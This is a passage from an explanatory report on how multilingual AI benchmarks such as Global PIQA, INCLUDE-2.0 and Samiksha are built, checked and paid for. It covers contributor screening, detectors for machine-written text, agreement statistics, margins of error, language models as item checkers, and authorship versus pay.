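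The organisers now take a sample of the ratings back to experts and the civil-society groups, which partly addresses the problem with accuracy. CIP reports that the experts' judgments agreed with the community's but does not say how closely.

CIP also gives an example of a reply that a factual test would probably accept. A woman writes in a mixture of Hindi and English, beginning "My husband kabhi kabhi hits me" ("My husband sometimes hits me"). She doesn't want to send him to jail and asks what she can do to stay safe. The chatbot summarizes India's domestic violence law accurately, but it replies in English and doesn't address her dilemma. In CIP's preferred reply, the chatbot uses the same mixture of languages and offers her the number of a confidential helpline. A translated test is unlikely to include her question as she wrote it, because a translator would normally put all of it into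 Hindi.

### Naturalness, difficulty, comparability and cost

| | Global PIQA, native part | INCLUDE-2.0 | Samiksha pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the subjects | The contributors | Examiners | Five health organisations, through interviews |
| Who wrote the questions | The contributors | Examiners | 15 paid speakers |
| How replies are scored | One right and one wrong solution | The exam's official answer | Speakers' ratings and preferences |
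| Size | 13,600 items in 136 varieties | Over 220,000 items in 91 languages | 810 questions in three languages |

Samiksha's questions are the most natural because the writers only had to ask for help. A contributor to Global PIQA had to write two nearly identical solutions, which nobody does in conversation. Exam questions are real texts that people have had to read, but their language is formal. An exam board may also have translated an exam from another national language, so a question collected locally can still contain translationese.

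Global PIQA is meant to be easy for people. In 12 of its varieties, native speakers tried some of the native items without seeing the answers or compared their answers with another speaker's. They averaged 95%, and none of the 15 scored below 91%. The best models now also average over 90%, so the test can do little to distinguish them in well-supported languages. INCLUDE-2.0 has much harder questions, some from university and professional exams, but a low score on a law exam doesn't mean a model lacks everyday knowledge of a country. In Samiksha, the difficulty depends partly on the rater. Almost any chatbot can say something about a child who spends too long on the phone, but one parent may be satisfied with a reply that another finds useless.

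All three sets of questions can compare models within a language, but none can show that a model is better in one language than in another. Romanou and colleagues warn against using INCLUDE-2.0 that way because each language has different exams. Samiksha comes a little closer to allowing that comparison, since its writers covered the same themes in all three of its languages. But different people rated the replies in each language, and the Malayalam ratings varied about one and a half times as much as the Hindi ones.

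The costs are hard to compare because the projects paid for different things. Global PIQA offered authorship instead of wages, so it relied mainly on several hundred researchers giving their time. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that the multilingual tests covering the most languages generally rely most on translation, while those most rooted in local culture cover few languages. Global PIQA is an exception, but it has only 100 native items per variety. Collecting exams is the best way to get a large number of items. INCLUDE-2.0 let contributors choose between authorship and a basic rate of 50 to 70 US cents per question.

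Samiksha's questions were the cheapest to write, at 10 rupees (about 11 cents) each, or roughly $95 in wages for all 810. Speakers earned 20 rupees for each evaluation task, so paying one person to rate a model's reply to every question would cost about $185, or twice as much as writing the questions. Every new model needs new ratings, an expense that a test with an answer key doesn't have.

Using language models as raters would save money, but the two that Hamna and colleagues tried, GPT-4o and the Indian model Sarvam-M, agreed little with human raters. Both gave nearly every reply high marks, and their scores correlated with people's at only about 0.13, which means they explained less than 2% of the variation in the human ratings. Newer models may rate more accurately, but a project would have to collect human ratings in each language to find out.

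## How the items are checked

Different checks catch different faults, so projects tend to combine several. They can test whether contributors speak the language, run the submissions through software, ask another speaker to read each item, and review the whole collection centrally. When Malayalam speakers rechecked their part of *Global PIQA*, they found 22 questions that made no sense in Malayalam, even though the questions had passed several software filters and a review by an organiser who read them in English translation. The project replaced them.

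### Testing the contributors

Many projects, including Aya, accept contributors' own reports of which languages they speak. *Gold vs. Translation* recruited native speakers with professional language experience through ProZ.com, a website for translators. This works for Danish or Estonian, but the IrokoBench team had trouble finding professional translators for some African languages.

A short vocabulary test could help. *One test, many tongues* (van Rijn, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that builds such a test from any large text in a language. The program picks rare words from the text and invents non-words with similar letter patterns. Participants say whether each word is real. They see the words as images, so they can't paste them into a search engine. The test takes about a minute, and the team has made versions for 60 languages from Wikipedia and for 1,939 from translations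 of the Bible.

In an experiment with 303 people and eight languages, participants averaged 88% in their native language, 68% in other languages of the same branch (such as German for a Dutch speaker), and 56% in unrelated languages, where guessing would give about 50%. Native and non-native scores overlapped somewhat, with their averages 2.6 standard deviations apart. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped and equally spread, a pass mark halfway between the two averages would reject about one in ten native speakers and accept about one in ten non-native speakers. On a second recruitment platform the gap was smaller, and both error rates would be about one in seven.

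The test can therefore screen out people who don't know the language, but a project shouldn't reject someone for narrowly failing it. It can't show whether a person writes natural sentences or knows what people in the country eat today, so someone who emigrated 30 years ago might pass easily. The Bible versions may favour people who know religious vocabulary, although they could also distinguish native speakers from speakers of related languages.

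### Automatic filters

Software is good at finding mechanical faults. *Global PIQA* first removed exact duplicates and items whose two solutions were identical, then applied length and overlap filters to help choose 100 items per variety. It adjusted the lengths for each language before comparing them, because computers store a Tamil letter as three bytes and an English letter as one.

The overlap filter compares words, so it can't detect when two questions have the same meaning but different wording. For 24 languages, the organisers had no suitable tool for dividing text into units and split it at the spaces instead. The filter therefore counted two grammatical forms of one word as different words, which probably let some near-duplicates through in languages with many word endings.

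Programs that identify languages have trouble telling closely related ones apart. For *HPLT 3.0* (2025), a huge collection of web text, native or fluent speakers inspected samples in 23 languages. They found few documents in the wrong language overall, but the Bosnian data was mostly Serbian, and the Asturian data often contained Spanish. A benchmark project using such a program might not notice when a contributor slips into a larger, closely related language.

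### Machine-written submissions

Contributors may also submit text that a machine wrote or translated. Detectors for such text work badly outside the languages they were trained on. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, tried five popular English-trained detectors on Kazakh, using human passages that were online before ChatGPT existed. One detector flagged 81.4% of the human passages, while another flagged no passages, whether human or machine-written.

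A third detector, Fakespot, flagged 25.5% of the human passages and about 36% of the machine-written ones. If 50 out of 1,000 submissions were machine-written, Fakespot would flag about 18 of those and about 240 of the human-written ones, so 93% of its flags would be wrong.

Ozaman also built a detector for Kazakh. It wrongly flagged 0.9% of human passages and caught 85.2% of text from the models whose output it was trained on, but only 61.3% of text from two models that developers had adapted to Kazakh. These figures may somewhat overstate its accuracy because Ozaman chose the detector's settings after seeing test results. Most of the passages were also 120 to 320 words long, and shorter texts are harder to classify. Another detector trained on Kazakh wrongly flagged 24.4% of human texts cut to 50 words. Most test questions are probably even shorter, since *Global PIQA*'s organisers had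 to ask contributors to include some items of more than 25 words.

Machine translation is no easier to detect. Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to tell human translations from machine ones. On Swahili sentences from FLORES+, GPT-5 labelled 25% of the human translations and only 14% of the machine translations as machine-made, which is worse than guessing. The other two models were close to chance. Newer models may do better. Smaller models trained for the task did well on output from the translation programs they were trained on, but missed much more of the output from other programs. Giving them two to five sentences at a time helped, but many test items are only one or two sentences long.

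Neither study used text that contributors had submitted to a project, so neither shows how common the problem is. People may be better detectors than most of this software. Ozaman cites an experiment in which people judged whether Kazakh texts came from GPT-4o or Wikipedia and were right about 80% of the time. An error rate of about 20% is still too high to justify withholding someone's pay or credit.

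Prevention seems more promising. *Global PIQA* asked groups how they had written their items and labelled every item that a language model had drafted. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (Küpers, 2026) describes a planned translation test for two varieties of Oshiwambo, spoken in Namibia and Angola. Its translators will see the English sentence without any machine suggestions, so that their wording stays their own.

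### A second speaker

Another speaker can notice problems that software can't, such as a question that sounds odd or has two right answers. In 92 of *Global PIQA*'s 146 groups, more than one native speaker checked every item before submission. The organisers then chose the final 100 items for each language variety and sent them back to the contributors for a second check, which speakers of 126 of the 136 varieties completed.

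In that round the speakers changed 7.3% of the items, or between 900 and 1,000. The average edit affected about 8% of an item's characters, so many of the edits were probably to spelling or single words. The organisers do not report how many edits corrected a wrong answer. Native speakers have now validated 97.8% of the items more than once. This is thorough for a project of its size, but the reviewers included people who had written the items, so a second check was not always done by a different person.

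Reviewers are also more likely to accept an answer that someone has already marked as correct. In the spreadsheets for *Global PIQA*'s translated part, the right solution always came first. A stricter method is to hide the answers and have a speaker take the test, which makes questions with two defensible answers much easier to spot. The organisers did this for only some of the varieties in the native part, and then corrected items where the speaker's answer differed from the accepted one.

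Reviewing can introduce new errors too. Some reviewers correcting *Global PIQA*'s translations dragged rows to the wrong place in the spreadsheet, and others changed the English original to match a bad translation. The organisers looked for these mistakes by measuring how much each text had changed. If a corrected text barely resembles its own draft but closely matches a different item, it is probably in the wrong row.

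Any review also needs the power to remove items, which Aya's reviewers did not have.

### Reviewing a language through English

*Global PIQA* is a test in 100 languages, and its organisers can't read most of it. They first put about 20 items from each dataset through Google Translate to look for obvious problems. Then they had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate everything into English, and one organiser read the translations. This turned up two datasets in which many of the right and wrong answers had been swapped, a mistake that can be hard for a single group to notice. It also meant that every language was held to the same rules about what counted as too easy or off topic.

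Some of the roughly 2,000 items that the reader dropped may have been good. When speakers later corrected the English translations of the final items, they changed 48.7% of them. Many of these corrections must have been small, but in 18 languages the speakers changed more than 10% of the characters. The organisers repeated their review for those languages using the corrected English. They did not review the discarded items again, because the speakers had corrected only the translations of items that were still in the test.

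Items that depend on a distinction English lacks are most at risk of being wrongly deleted. Russian, for example, has separate everyday words for light blue and dark blue. If a question's two solutions differ only in that word, both may be translated as "blue", and an English reader would think the question was broken. The organisers had a Gemini model check the final items for pairs of solutions that seemed to mean the same thing in English. It flagged about 2%, which native speakers then reviewed again. Running this check before deleting any items would have protected more good ones. It would matter even more in a project that discards a larger share of its items, such as the African Trust and Safety LLM Benchmark, which went from 42,000 prompts to 4,216.

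### Measuring agreement

When two people label the same items, the simplest measure of agreement is the share on which they gave the same label. This can be misleading if one label is very common, because two people who use it nearly all the time will agree often even if they aren't paying attention. Cohen's kappa tries to correct for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

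Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement is estimated by multiplying the shares of items to which the two raters gave each label, then adding the results across labels.

Suppose two raters label 100 items. Both call 94 of them culturally specific, and they disagree on the other six, with each rater calling three of those specific. Each rater has then labeled 97 items "specific" and three "not specific."

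- Observed agreement is 94/100 = 0.94.
- Chance agreement is 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.9418.
- Kappa is (0.94 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418), or about −0.03.

The raters agreed on 94% of the items, but their kappa is slightly below zero, which means they agreed slightly less often than expected by chance. If they had agreed that 47 items were specific and 47 were not, with their six disagreements split evenly in each direction, they would still have agreed on 94% of the items, but kappa would be 0.88.

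Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement. With two labels, the estimate is 2 × q × (1 − q), where q is the average share of items that the raters called specific. Here that is 2 × 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.0582, so AC1 is (0.94 − 0.0582) / (1 − 0.0582), or about 0.94.

AC1 and kappa are both useful here because they reflect different things. AC1 reflects how rarely the two raters disagreed. The low kappa reflects the fact that they never both labelled the same item as not culturally specific, so their labels give no evidence that they can recognise such items. A project that only wants to know whether a second rater would agree with most of its labels can rely on AC1, but one that needs to find the few non-specific items should worry about the low kappa.

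The same thing happened with real data in *Gold vs. Translation*, where three people per language labelled 100 native test questions as culturally sensitive or not. The table shows Fleiss' kappa, which allows more than two raters.

| Language | Questions most raters called sensitive | All three raters agreed | Fleiss' kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 97 | 84% | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Estonian | 22 | 91% | 0.83 | 0.91 |
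| Lithuanian | 66 | 80% | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Norwegian | 75 | 65% | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Swedish | 59 | 83% | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The Danish and Swedish raters were unanimous about equally often, but the Danish kappa is less than a third of the Swedish one. Of the 300 Danish ratings, 277 were "sensitive". With 84% unanimity, this implies that all three raters called 82 questions sensitive and two not sensitive. On the other 16, one rater disagreed with the other two. Kappa depends heavily on these few cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.51. In Norwegian, every measure is fairly low, which suggests real uncertainty about what the label means.

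These figures come from the raters' first labels, before anyone used a language model to review them. That makes them more informative than MasakhaNER's agreement figures, which the team measured after the annotators had discussed their differences. But even high agreement between independent raters doesn't prove that the labels are correct, because the raters may share a misconception.

### When disagreement should stay

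Some disagreements come from carelessness or unclear instructions. Two people inspected Czech text for *HPLT 3.0*, and one marked 34% of it as unnatural while the other marked 1%. They evidently had different ideas of what "unnatural" meant, and a few shared examples might have helped them agree more closely.

Other disagreements reflect real variation in the language. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) discuss a French test with two versions of a sentence saying that most of Pierre's friends are organising a party. One uses the plural verb *organisent* and the other the singular *organise*. Twelve native speakers of Quebec French split evenly over which was better. French speakers use both forms after *la majorité des*, so asking more people would not have settled which one was right.

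A project can identify the kind of disagreement by looking at who disagrees. If one rater differs from everyone else on many kinds of items, the rater may need better instructions. If people from one region consistently give a different answer, the item probably needs a regional label or a second accepted answer. If speakers from the same place split evenly, the item is unsuitable for a multiple-choice score, though it may still interest linguists.

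Keeping the variation is easier for open-ended answers. In the planned Oshiwambo test, two translators will independently translate the same 30 sentences in each of the two varieties. Küpers intends to publish both versions as equally valid and to measure how much they differ. If two fluent translators often choose different words, a model that matches neither exactly may still have translated well.

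### What 100 items can show

Even with perfect items, a score from 100 questions is an estimate. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / 100, or 0.03. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 6 percentage points, so if a model scores 90%, its true accuracy on questions of this kind might be anywhere from 84% to 96%. At 75% accuracy, the margin is about 8.5 points.

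Comparing two models on the same questions is somewhat more precise, because only the questions that exactly one of them gets right affect the comparison. Suppose one model scores 95 and the other 90, with six questions that only the first gets right and one that only the second gets right. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still happen about one time in eight, so a five-point lead in one language is not enough to choose between them with confidence.

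A margin of this size can't explain large gaps between languages, however. The best model answers only about a third of *Global PIQA*'s translated questions correctly in Ekpeye, compared with more than 95% in most languages. Averages are also reliable, because the margin at 90% accuracy is only about half a point across all 13,600 native items. The test is therefore much better at ranking models overall than at ranking them in Hausa or Icelandic.

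A project would need about 860 questions to get the margin in one language down to 2 points. Dividing a small test into topics makes the margin for each topic wider. The planned Oshiwambo test will have 600 items, but its headline score uses 180. That leaves about nine for each feature tested, such as negation or polite forms of address, so each item counts for about a ninth of that feature's score.

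The margins of error also don't account for mistakes in the accepted answers. If five of 100 accepted answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 95%. Adding questions would not fix this, but it would help to have speakers take the test without seeing the accepted answers.

### Language models as checkers

Hiring speakers to check hundreds of items is slow, so Tang and Qu tested whether language models could do it instead. They used pairs of sentences in which one is meant to be acceptable and the other not. There were 348 English pairs, each judged by about 20 people, and the 1,693 Quebec French pairs. They counted a pair as suspect if half the people or fewer chose the sentence that the test's makers had marked as acceptable.

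When Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna chose the better sentence in each English pair, they found only 9% to 20% of the suspect pairs, while a single person found 47%. These percentages are uncertain because there were only 19 suspect English pairs. The models agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did, but a checker that approved everything would also have scored about 95%, because about 95% of the pairs were sound. In French, the models found 38% to 46% of the suspect pairs, and a single person found half.

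Asking the models to rate each sentence separately caught more suspect pairs but also threw out many sound ones. In French, Gemini flagged 426 pairs, only 85 of which were suspect, and missed another 27 suspect pairs. One sound pair is about a painter's choice of *matériaux* (materials). The rejected version has *médiums*, which looks more like the English "mediums". Eleven of the 12 speakers preferred *matériaux*, but all seven automatic checkers that Tang and Qu tried flagged the pair.

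Gemini tended to discard pairs that other models also found hard. Ten smaller language models scored 18.9 points lower on the sound pairs that Gemini flagged than on the sound pairs it accepted. Removing everything Gemini flagged therefore raised their scores by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of pairs at random made no difference. The gap also appeared in Dutch, at 13.4 points. This is a serious problem for test builders because the checker removes questions that people can answer and models can't. The ranking of the ten models barely changed, so the main harm is that they all look more capable than they are.

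Models are likely to be worse checkers in languages with less digital text than English, French and Dutch, though there is less direct evidence for those languages. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), native speakers and GPT-5.2 scored 100 samples of language-teaching material in ten African languages. The native speakers mostly gave higher marks than the model, and their scores differed more from the model's in Yoruba and Zulu than in some of the other languages. In the Samiksha pilot in India, by contrast, the models gave nearly every reply high marks. Since models can be too harsh in one project and too generous in another, no standard correction can fix their scores.

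Training can make a model a better judge. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) had small models score answers in Basque. Training on examples in Basque, Spanish and English raised the average correlation with the reference scores from 0.57 to 0.77. But GPT-4o had written the answers to match those scores, so the correlation measures agreement with GPT-4o, not with Basque speakers.

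Many researchers skip this comparison with people, at least in the language they are studying. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used models as judges and found that researchers tended to trust these models too much and mostly relied on just one.

Models are more dependable at sorting questions by subject. In *Gold vs. Translation*, GPT-5.2 matched the majority of three native speakers on whether a question was culturally sensitive 90.6% of the time across the five languages. In Danish, however, it matched the majority on 92 of 100 questions, while a program that labeled every question sensitive would have matched on 97.

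Models can also help organisers decide where to send their human checkers. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) describes two separate rounds in which people rated translations from English into Hindi and Thai. Agreement between the rounds was close to zero or negative, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed much more with one round than with the other. The paper takes this as a sign that something went wrong in one of the rounds. A model can make the same mistakes as a careless rater, so a speaker would still have to find out which round was at fault.

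A project could use a model to check test items in the same way, with a speaker reading every flagged item before anyone deletes it. That would keep hard but sound items in the test. It would not catch bad items the model had approved, so speakers would also have to read a random sample of the approved items.

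## Credit and pay for contributors

*Global PIQA* asked each group for 100 questions, which would take one person nearly 17 hours to write at ten minutes per question. Projects mostly reward this kind of work with money or with authorship of the paper that presents the benchmark. Authorship costs the organisers almost nothing. It can help a student win a PhD place or a young researcher find a job, but it is worth much less to a nurse or schoolteacher who speaks Ekpeye.

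### Authorship for a dataset

*Global PIQA* offered authorship to everyone who had worked on a dataset it included, from undergraduates to professors. The minimum of 100 questions applied to each group, so four people could share the writing and each earn the same credit as someone who wrote all 100 alone. Groups that submitted several hundred questions got nothing extra.

Under this rule, a group whose dataset is rejected receives nothing for its work. The organisers reduced this risk, but did not eliminate it, by helping groups that had fewer than 100 usable questions. Contributors from sanctioned institutions also lost their credit, regardless of the quality of their questions, when publication venues barred work with co-authors from those institutions.

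### Thresholds and points

Other projects set a minimum for each person. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for programs that identify the language of a text. Contributors marked the parts of web documents written in their language, and anyone who completed at least 100 documents could become an author. For some languages the organisers had found fewer than 100 documents, so a contributor who completed all of them also qualified. Without that exception, speakers of the languages with the least text online could not have earned authorship.

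Some projects use points to credit contributors, because a simple count doesn't work when people do different jobs. *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?* (Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues, 2025) describes SEA-VL, a collection of captioned images from 11 Southeast Asian countries. Contributors sent in their own photographs with captions in English and their native language. A photograph earned two points if it showed Indonesia, Singapore or the Philippines, three for Thailand, Malaysia or Vietnam, and four for the other five countries. Checking someone else's photograph earned one point. People with at least 200 points became authors, listed in order of their totals, and the organisers thanked the rest in the acknowledgements.

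Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *MMTEB*, awarded points for contributions to a benchmark of embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can find similar ones. Contributors needed 10 points to qualify as co-authors. Adding a dataset earned two points, plus four for each language new to the benchmark. Reviewing someone else's submission earned two, and fixing a software bug usually earned two to ten.

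| Project | What earned authorship | One way to get there |
|---|---|---|
| Global PIQA | Work on an accepted dataset | Write 100 questions, alone or in a group |
| CommonLID | 100 documents, or all there were | Mark the language of 100 web documents |
| SEA-VL | 200 points | Submit 50 photographs from Laos, or check 200 photographs |
| MMTEB | 10 points | Add one dataset that brings in two new languages |

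Contributors can therefore earn authorship for very different amounts of work. Checking 200 photographs at a minute each would take a little over three hours, about a fifth of the time it would take to write 100 questions at ten minutes each.

Thresholds also seem to influence how much work people do. In the MMTEB points table, 87 people reached 10 points, and 17 of them had exactly 10. Ten others had six points or fewer, and nobody had seven, eight or nine. Some contributors probably stopped as soon as they qualified. The organisers may also have helped a few people reach 10, because they decided the points for writing and coordination by discussion, and two of the 17 earned all their points that way. In CommonLID, most contributors did between 100 and 200 documents. Ten did more than 1,000, though the extra work earned them only a higher place on the project's public leaderboard.

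Projects can also offer more points for work that is scarce. SEA-VL did this with limited success. Myanmar has about nine times as many people as Singapore, and its photographs earned twice as many points, yet contributors supplied 586 images relevant to Myanmar and 1,542 relevant to Singapore. They supplied 12 for Timor-Leste, which also had the top rate. Extra points can't do much in a country where few people have heard of the project.

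MMTEB's four points per language rewarded datasets that covered many languages, regardless of quality. For the main multilingual benchmark, Enevoldsen and colleagues cut 550 tasks to 343 by removing machine translations, datasets with unclear licences and very specialised material. They then dropped tasks whose results they could predict from the others, which left about 130. The points system seems reasonable for an open project, since contributors know in advance what they will get, but being named on the paper doesn't guarantee that a contributor's data is in the main test.

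### INCLUDE-2.0's pay scale

Romanou and colleagues let people who supplied new data for INCLUDE-2.0, the large collection of exam questions, choose between authorship and money. They paid those who chose money for each question-answer pair.

| Pairs delivered | Rate per pair | Pay at the top of the band, before bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| 300–500 | $0.50 | $250 |
| 501–800 | $0.60 | $480 |
| 801–1,200 | $0.65 | $780 |
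| 1,201–2,000 | $0.70 | $1,400 |
| Over 2,000 | $50 for each extra 1,000 pairs | – |

There were two bonuses. Some exam files had to be taken apart by hand before software could extract the questions, and these earned another five cents per pair. The project also added 5% to the total if the questions came from one or two subject areas, and 10% if they came from more. For up to 2,000 pairs, the formula is:

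pay = number of pairs × (rate + parsing bonus) × subject multiplier

Someone who delivered 1,000 pairs that needed parsing, from more than two subject areas, would earn 1,000 × (0.65 + 0.05) × 1.10 = $770.

Whether that is good pay depends on how long the work took. If we assume three minutes a pair, including the time spent finding the exams, 1,000 pairs would take 50 hours and the pay would be about $15 an hour. If we assume ten minutes, they would take 167 hours and the pay would be under $5 an hour. To earn $10 an hour, the contributor would have to average about 4.6 minutes a pair.

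Once a contributor passes 500 pairs, the scale applies the higher rate to every pair, so the 501st raises the basic pay from $250 to about $301. Beyond 2,000 pairs, each extra one earns five cents, which at three minutes a pair is $1 an hour. That discourages people from adding questions in a language that already has plenty, but it is very poor pay for anyone who continues. A third subject area adds only $35 to the pay for the 1,000 pairs in the example, which gives contributors little reason to look for another set of exams.

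The pay scale is also hardest on people whose languages have few exams. Someone who finds 1,500 questions in a widely spoken language earns 70 cents for each, while someone who finds 300 in one with few speakers earns 50 cents for each, though those questions probably took longer to find. SEA-VL instead gave more points for photographs from countries with few contributors.

The minimum of 300 questions may have affected how many questions each language has. Of the 91 languages in INCLUDE-2.0, 15 have between 245 and 321 questions, and only four have between 322 and 398. One would expect this if many contributors delivered about 300 questions and native speakers then removed some.

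### Hourly pay and Karya's rates

MasakhaNER 2.0 paid its annotators $10 an hour, which came to about five cents a sentence. Difficult texts take longer, and a project pays for that extra time if it pays by the hour but not if it pays per item. Hourly pay suits work that needs slow, careful reading, but the organisers have to trust workers' reports of their hours or find a way to record the hours themselves.

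Karya paid the writers of Samiksha's health questions about 11 cents per question, so someone who wrote 50 earned less than $6. That works out to nearly $7 an hour at one minute per question, a little over $2 at three minutes, and about 70 cents at ten. The questions were probably quicker to write than most test items because the writers did not need to supply answers.

INCLUDE-2.0's lowest pay rate is more than four times Karya's, although INCLUDE-2.0's contributors collected questions that examiners had already written. Living costs explain some of the difference in pay between India and Europe, but INCLUDE-2.0 covers 14 Indian languages, and its published pay scale does not vary by country. An Indian contributor could therefore have earned far more for copying an exam question than for writing a new one for Samiksha.

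A single payment also gives the worker no share of later earnings from the data. The revenue sharing that Marivate proposes could work for speech recordings or training data that companies buy. It would do little for people who write an open benchmark, because nobody pays for a copy. Their first payment is likely to be their only one, so it matters more that it is fair.

### Do authors write better questions?

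*Global PIQA* rewards contributors with authorship partly to get better questions. Citing Fort and colleagues (2011), its organisers argue that researchers have reason to write good questions because they know the field and benefit from authorship, while outside annotators who work for pay have little incentive to do so. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues make a similar argument, also citing Fort, and report that their contributors were engaged and produced better annotations than they might have expected from crowdworkers.

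Neither project compared its authors with a paid group. Both also recruited mainly NLP researchers, who differ from the average crowdworker in training as well as in reward. If their work was better, the reason may be that they understood what a benchmark is for, and they might have done equally good work for $15 an hour.

Contributors who were offered authorship still made mistakes. *Global PIQA* had to drop about 2,000 items. In CommonLID, some contributors misread the instructions and labelled single words instead of lines, or marked a whole page as one language when it contained several. Some also seem to have overused the button that selects everything on the page.

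CommonLID's figures for agreement look better. Of the lines labelled by more than one person, only 3.2% had conflicting labels, mostly between kinds of Arabic. But only 12.9% of all lines had a second annotator. Contributors also chose their language in advance and read documents that software had already sorted by language, so they had few opportunities to disagree. The figures don't show how well these contributors would do on a harder task, such as writing plausible wrong answers.

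Pay and authorship also create more similar incentives than the argument suggests. INCLUDE-2.0's formula pays for the number of pairs and the range of subjects, with nothing extra for accuracy. An authorship threshold has the same weakness, because every document counts equally, however carefully the contributor reads it. Having their names on the paper may make contributors more careful, but when there are 350 names, few readers will connect a bad question in one language with the person who wrote it.

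Paid projects can encourage careful work through screening, checks and payment terms. For the extended version of BLEnD, the test of everyday life in different countries, Ousidhoum and colleagues gave people a 30-question qualifying test and then mixed attention checks into the work. A project can also withhold part of the pay until a second speaker has approved the items. These measures cost money, but any good benchmark needs a second person to review the questions, no matter who writes them.

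INCLUDE-2.0 could provide better evidence than the evidence above, because some of its contributors chose money and others chose authorship for the same work. If its organisers published the share of each group's questions that native speakers had to correct, readers could see whether the groups differed. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, because people chose their own reward. A small pilot that assigned the rewards at random would be more convincing.

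### Who can afford to work for a paper

The main objection to unpaid work is that it limits who takes part. People with a salary or scholarship can spend two working days writing questions for a line on a CV, but people who earn by the day would lose two days' income for a credit that may be of no use to them. A benchmark that offers only authorship will therefore tend to attract students, academics and people in the technology industry, and its questions about food or manners will reflect how those people live.

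How these projects recruit makes this worse. *Global PIQA* and CommonLID looked for contributors in online research communities, on social media and through regional NLP networks. That makes sense when the reward is a research paper, but few grandparents or market traders will see the call. *Global PIQA*'s organisers acknowledge that their examples are snapshots from particular researchers and may not represent whole cultures.

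Five people are listed as authors on all three papers that present CommonLID, SEA-VL and INCLUDE-2.0, which cover different tasks. There is nothing wrong with contributing to several projects, and some people may simply enjoy the work. But the overlap is another hint that authorship appeals most to people who already want research papers, and that they will come back for the next one.

A project with a generous budget may still depend on personal contacts to recruit speakers of low-resource languages, where it most needs new people. For BLEnD, Ousidhoum and colleagues used Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, to find speakers of Japanese, French and Australian English. Prolific has too few speakers of low-resource languages, so the researchers leading the work on those languages had to find people themselves.

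Letting contributors choose between authorship and payment, as INCLUDE-2.0 did, is better than offering only one, because a student may want authorship while a retired teacher may prefer the money. But a student who needs both and takes the money gives up credit for work that would have made someone else an author. The project's lead researchers probably don't face this choice, since universities normally pay their staff and also expect them to publish.

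Pay compensates people for their time, and authorship records who made something. If contributing 1,000 questions is enough to make someone an author, it is still enough when that person is paid. It would be fairer to pay everyone who wants to be paid and offer authorship to everyone who reaches the threshold. This would cost more, because some of those who now choose authorship would also ask for money, and the increase would reflect how much the benchmark had depended on free work.

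### Long author lists

CommonLID has 97 authors and Global PIQA has more than 350. Most people who cite such a paper name only the first one or two, so a contributor's credit depends heavily on the order of the names and who led the work.

Project leaders often work at institutions far from the speakers. INCLUDE-2.0's two lead authors are at EPFL, a Swiss university. Its paper lists 11 authors at the top and about 30 more in a separate block, alphabetically by first name. Two of CommonLID's three lead authors work for the Common Crawl Foundation, which publishes large copies of the web, and the third is at the research group EleutherAI. SEA-VL is closer to its region, since its first two authors both belong to SEACrowd and IndoNLP, networks that work on Southeast Asian and Indonesian languages.

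A points system can make the order of authors less arbitrary, but someone still has to decide how many points each job earns. In SEA-VL, anyone could submit or check photographs, while the organisers assigned the experiments, writing and management to selected people who had the computing power or the experience. Each of those assigned jobs earned at least 100 points, with no upper limit. A contributor would need to submit 50 photographs from Indonesia to earn 100 points. Cahyawijaya and colleagues explained the system at every town hall meeting, but people who already had expensive equipment and a publication record still had the best chance of being listed near the top.

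MMTEB gave unusually generous credit for checking other people's work. The contributor with the most points had 597, 326 of them from reviews. Reviewing is tedious, so a project that rewards only new items may struggle to find reviewers.

Authorship also traditionally means that a person can answer for the paper. A Slovak contributor cannot vouch for the Tamil questions, and with hundreds of authors, hardly anyone can vouch for the whole paper. Projects can address this by recording who did what. MMTEB publishes a table of every contributor's points and links each contribution to a record in its software archive. *Global PIQA* includes a short account of how each group made its dataset, and some groups have released their own descriptions, a few as long as a full paper. Other researchers can then cite the people who made the Tamil questions, which helps those people more than being one name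 among 350.

A project can also leave the speakers off the author list. BLEnD's extension needed at least 85 speakers to answer its questions, if nobody answered for more than one language or region. The paper has 30 authors, including the researchers who led the work on individual languages, so most of the speakers whose answers decided what counts as correct are probably not authors. This may be a good bargain if they were paid properly, but they can't point to the test as their own work.

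### When companies use free work

Any company that sells AI models can use a benchmark to find out where a model fails before customers do, and it can advertise a good score. *Global PIQA*'s terms forbid training models on it, but a company can still test its models on it for free. Developers who collect web text for training need programs that can sort it by language, and CommonLID shows them which programs do that badly.

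If each of the 31,000 items submitted to *Global PIQA* took ten minutes, the groups spent about 5,200 unpaid hours writing them. At $10 an hour, that work would have cost roughly $52,000, not counting the later checks and translations. A large AI company could easily afford this, but a university group might need a grant. A few companies could also have split the cost and paid every contributor without any of them controlling the test.

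Many contributors would probably say they got what they wanted. CommonLID's organisers recruited researchers because people who work on a language want the tools for it to improve. A company that fixes its model's Yoruba is doing what a Yoruba contributor hoped for. Wikipedia's volunteers are also unpaid, and companies use their work too. Masakhane and Aya each attracted hundreds of people on similar terms.

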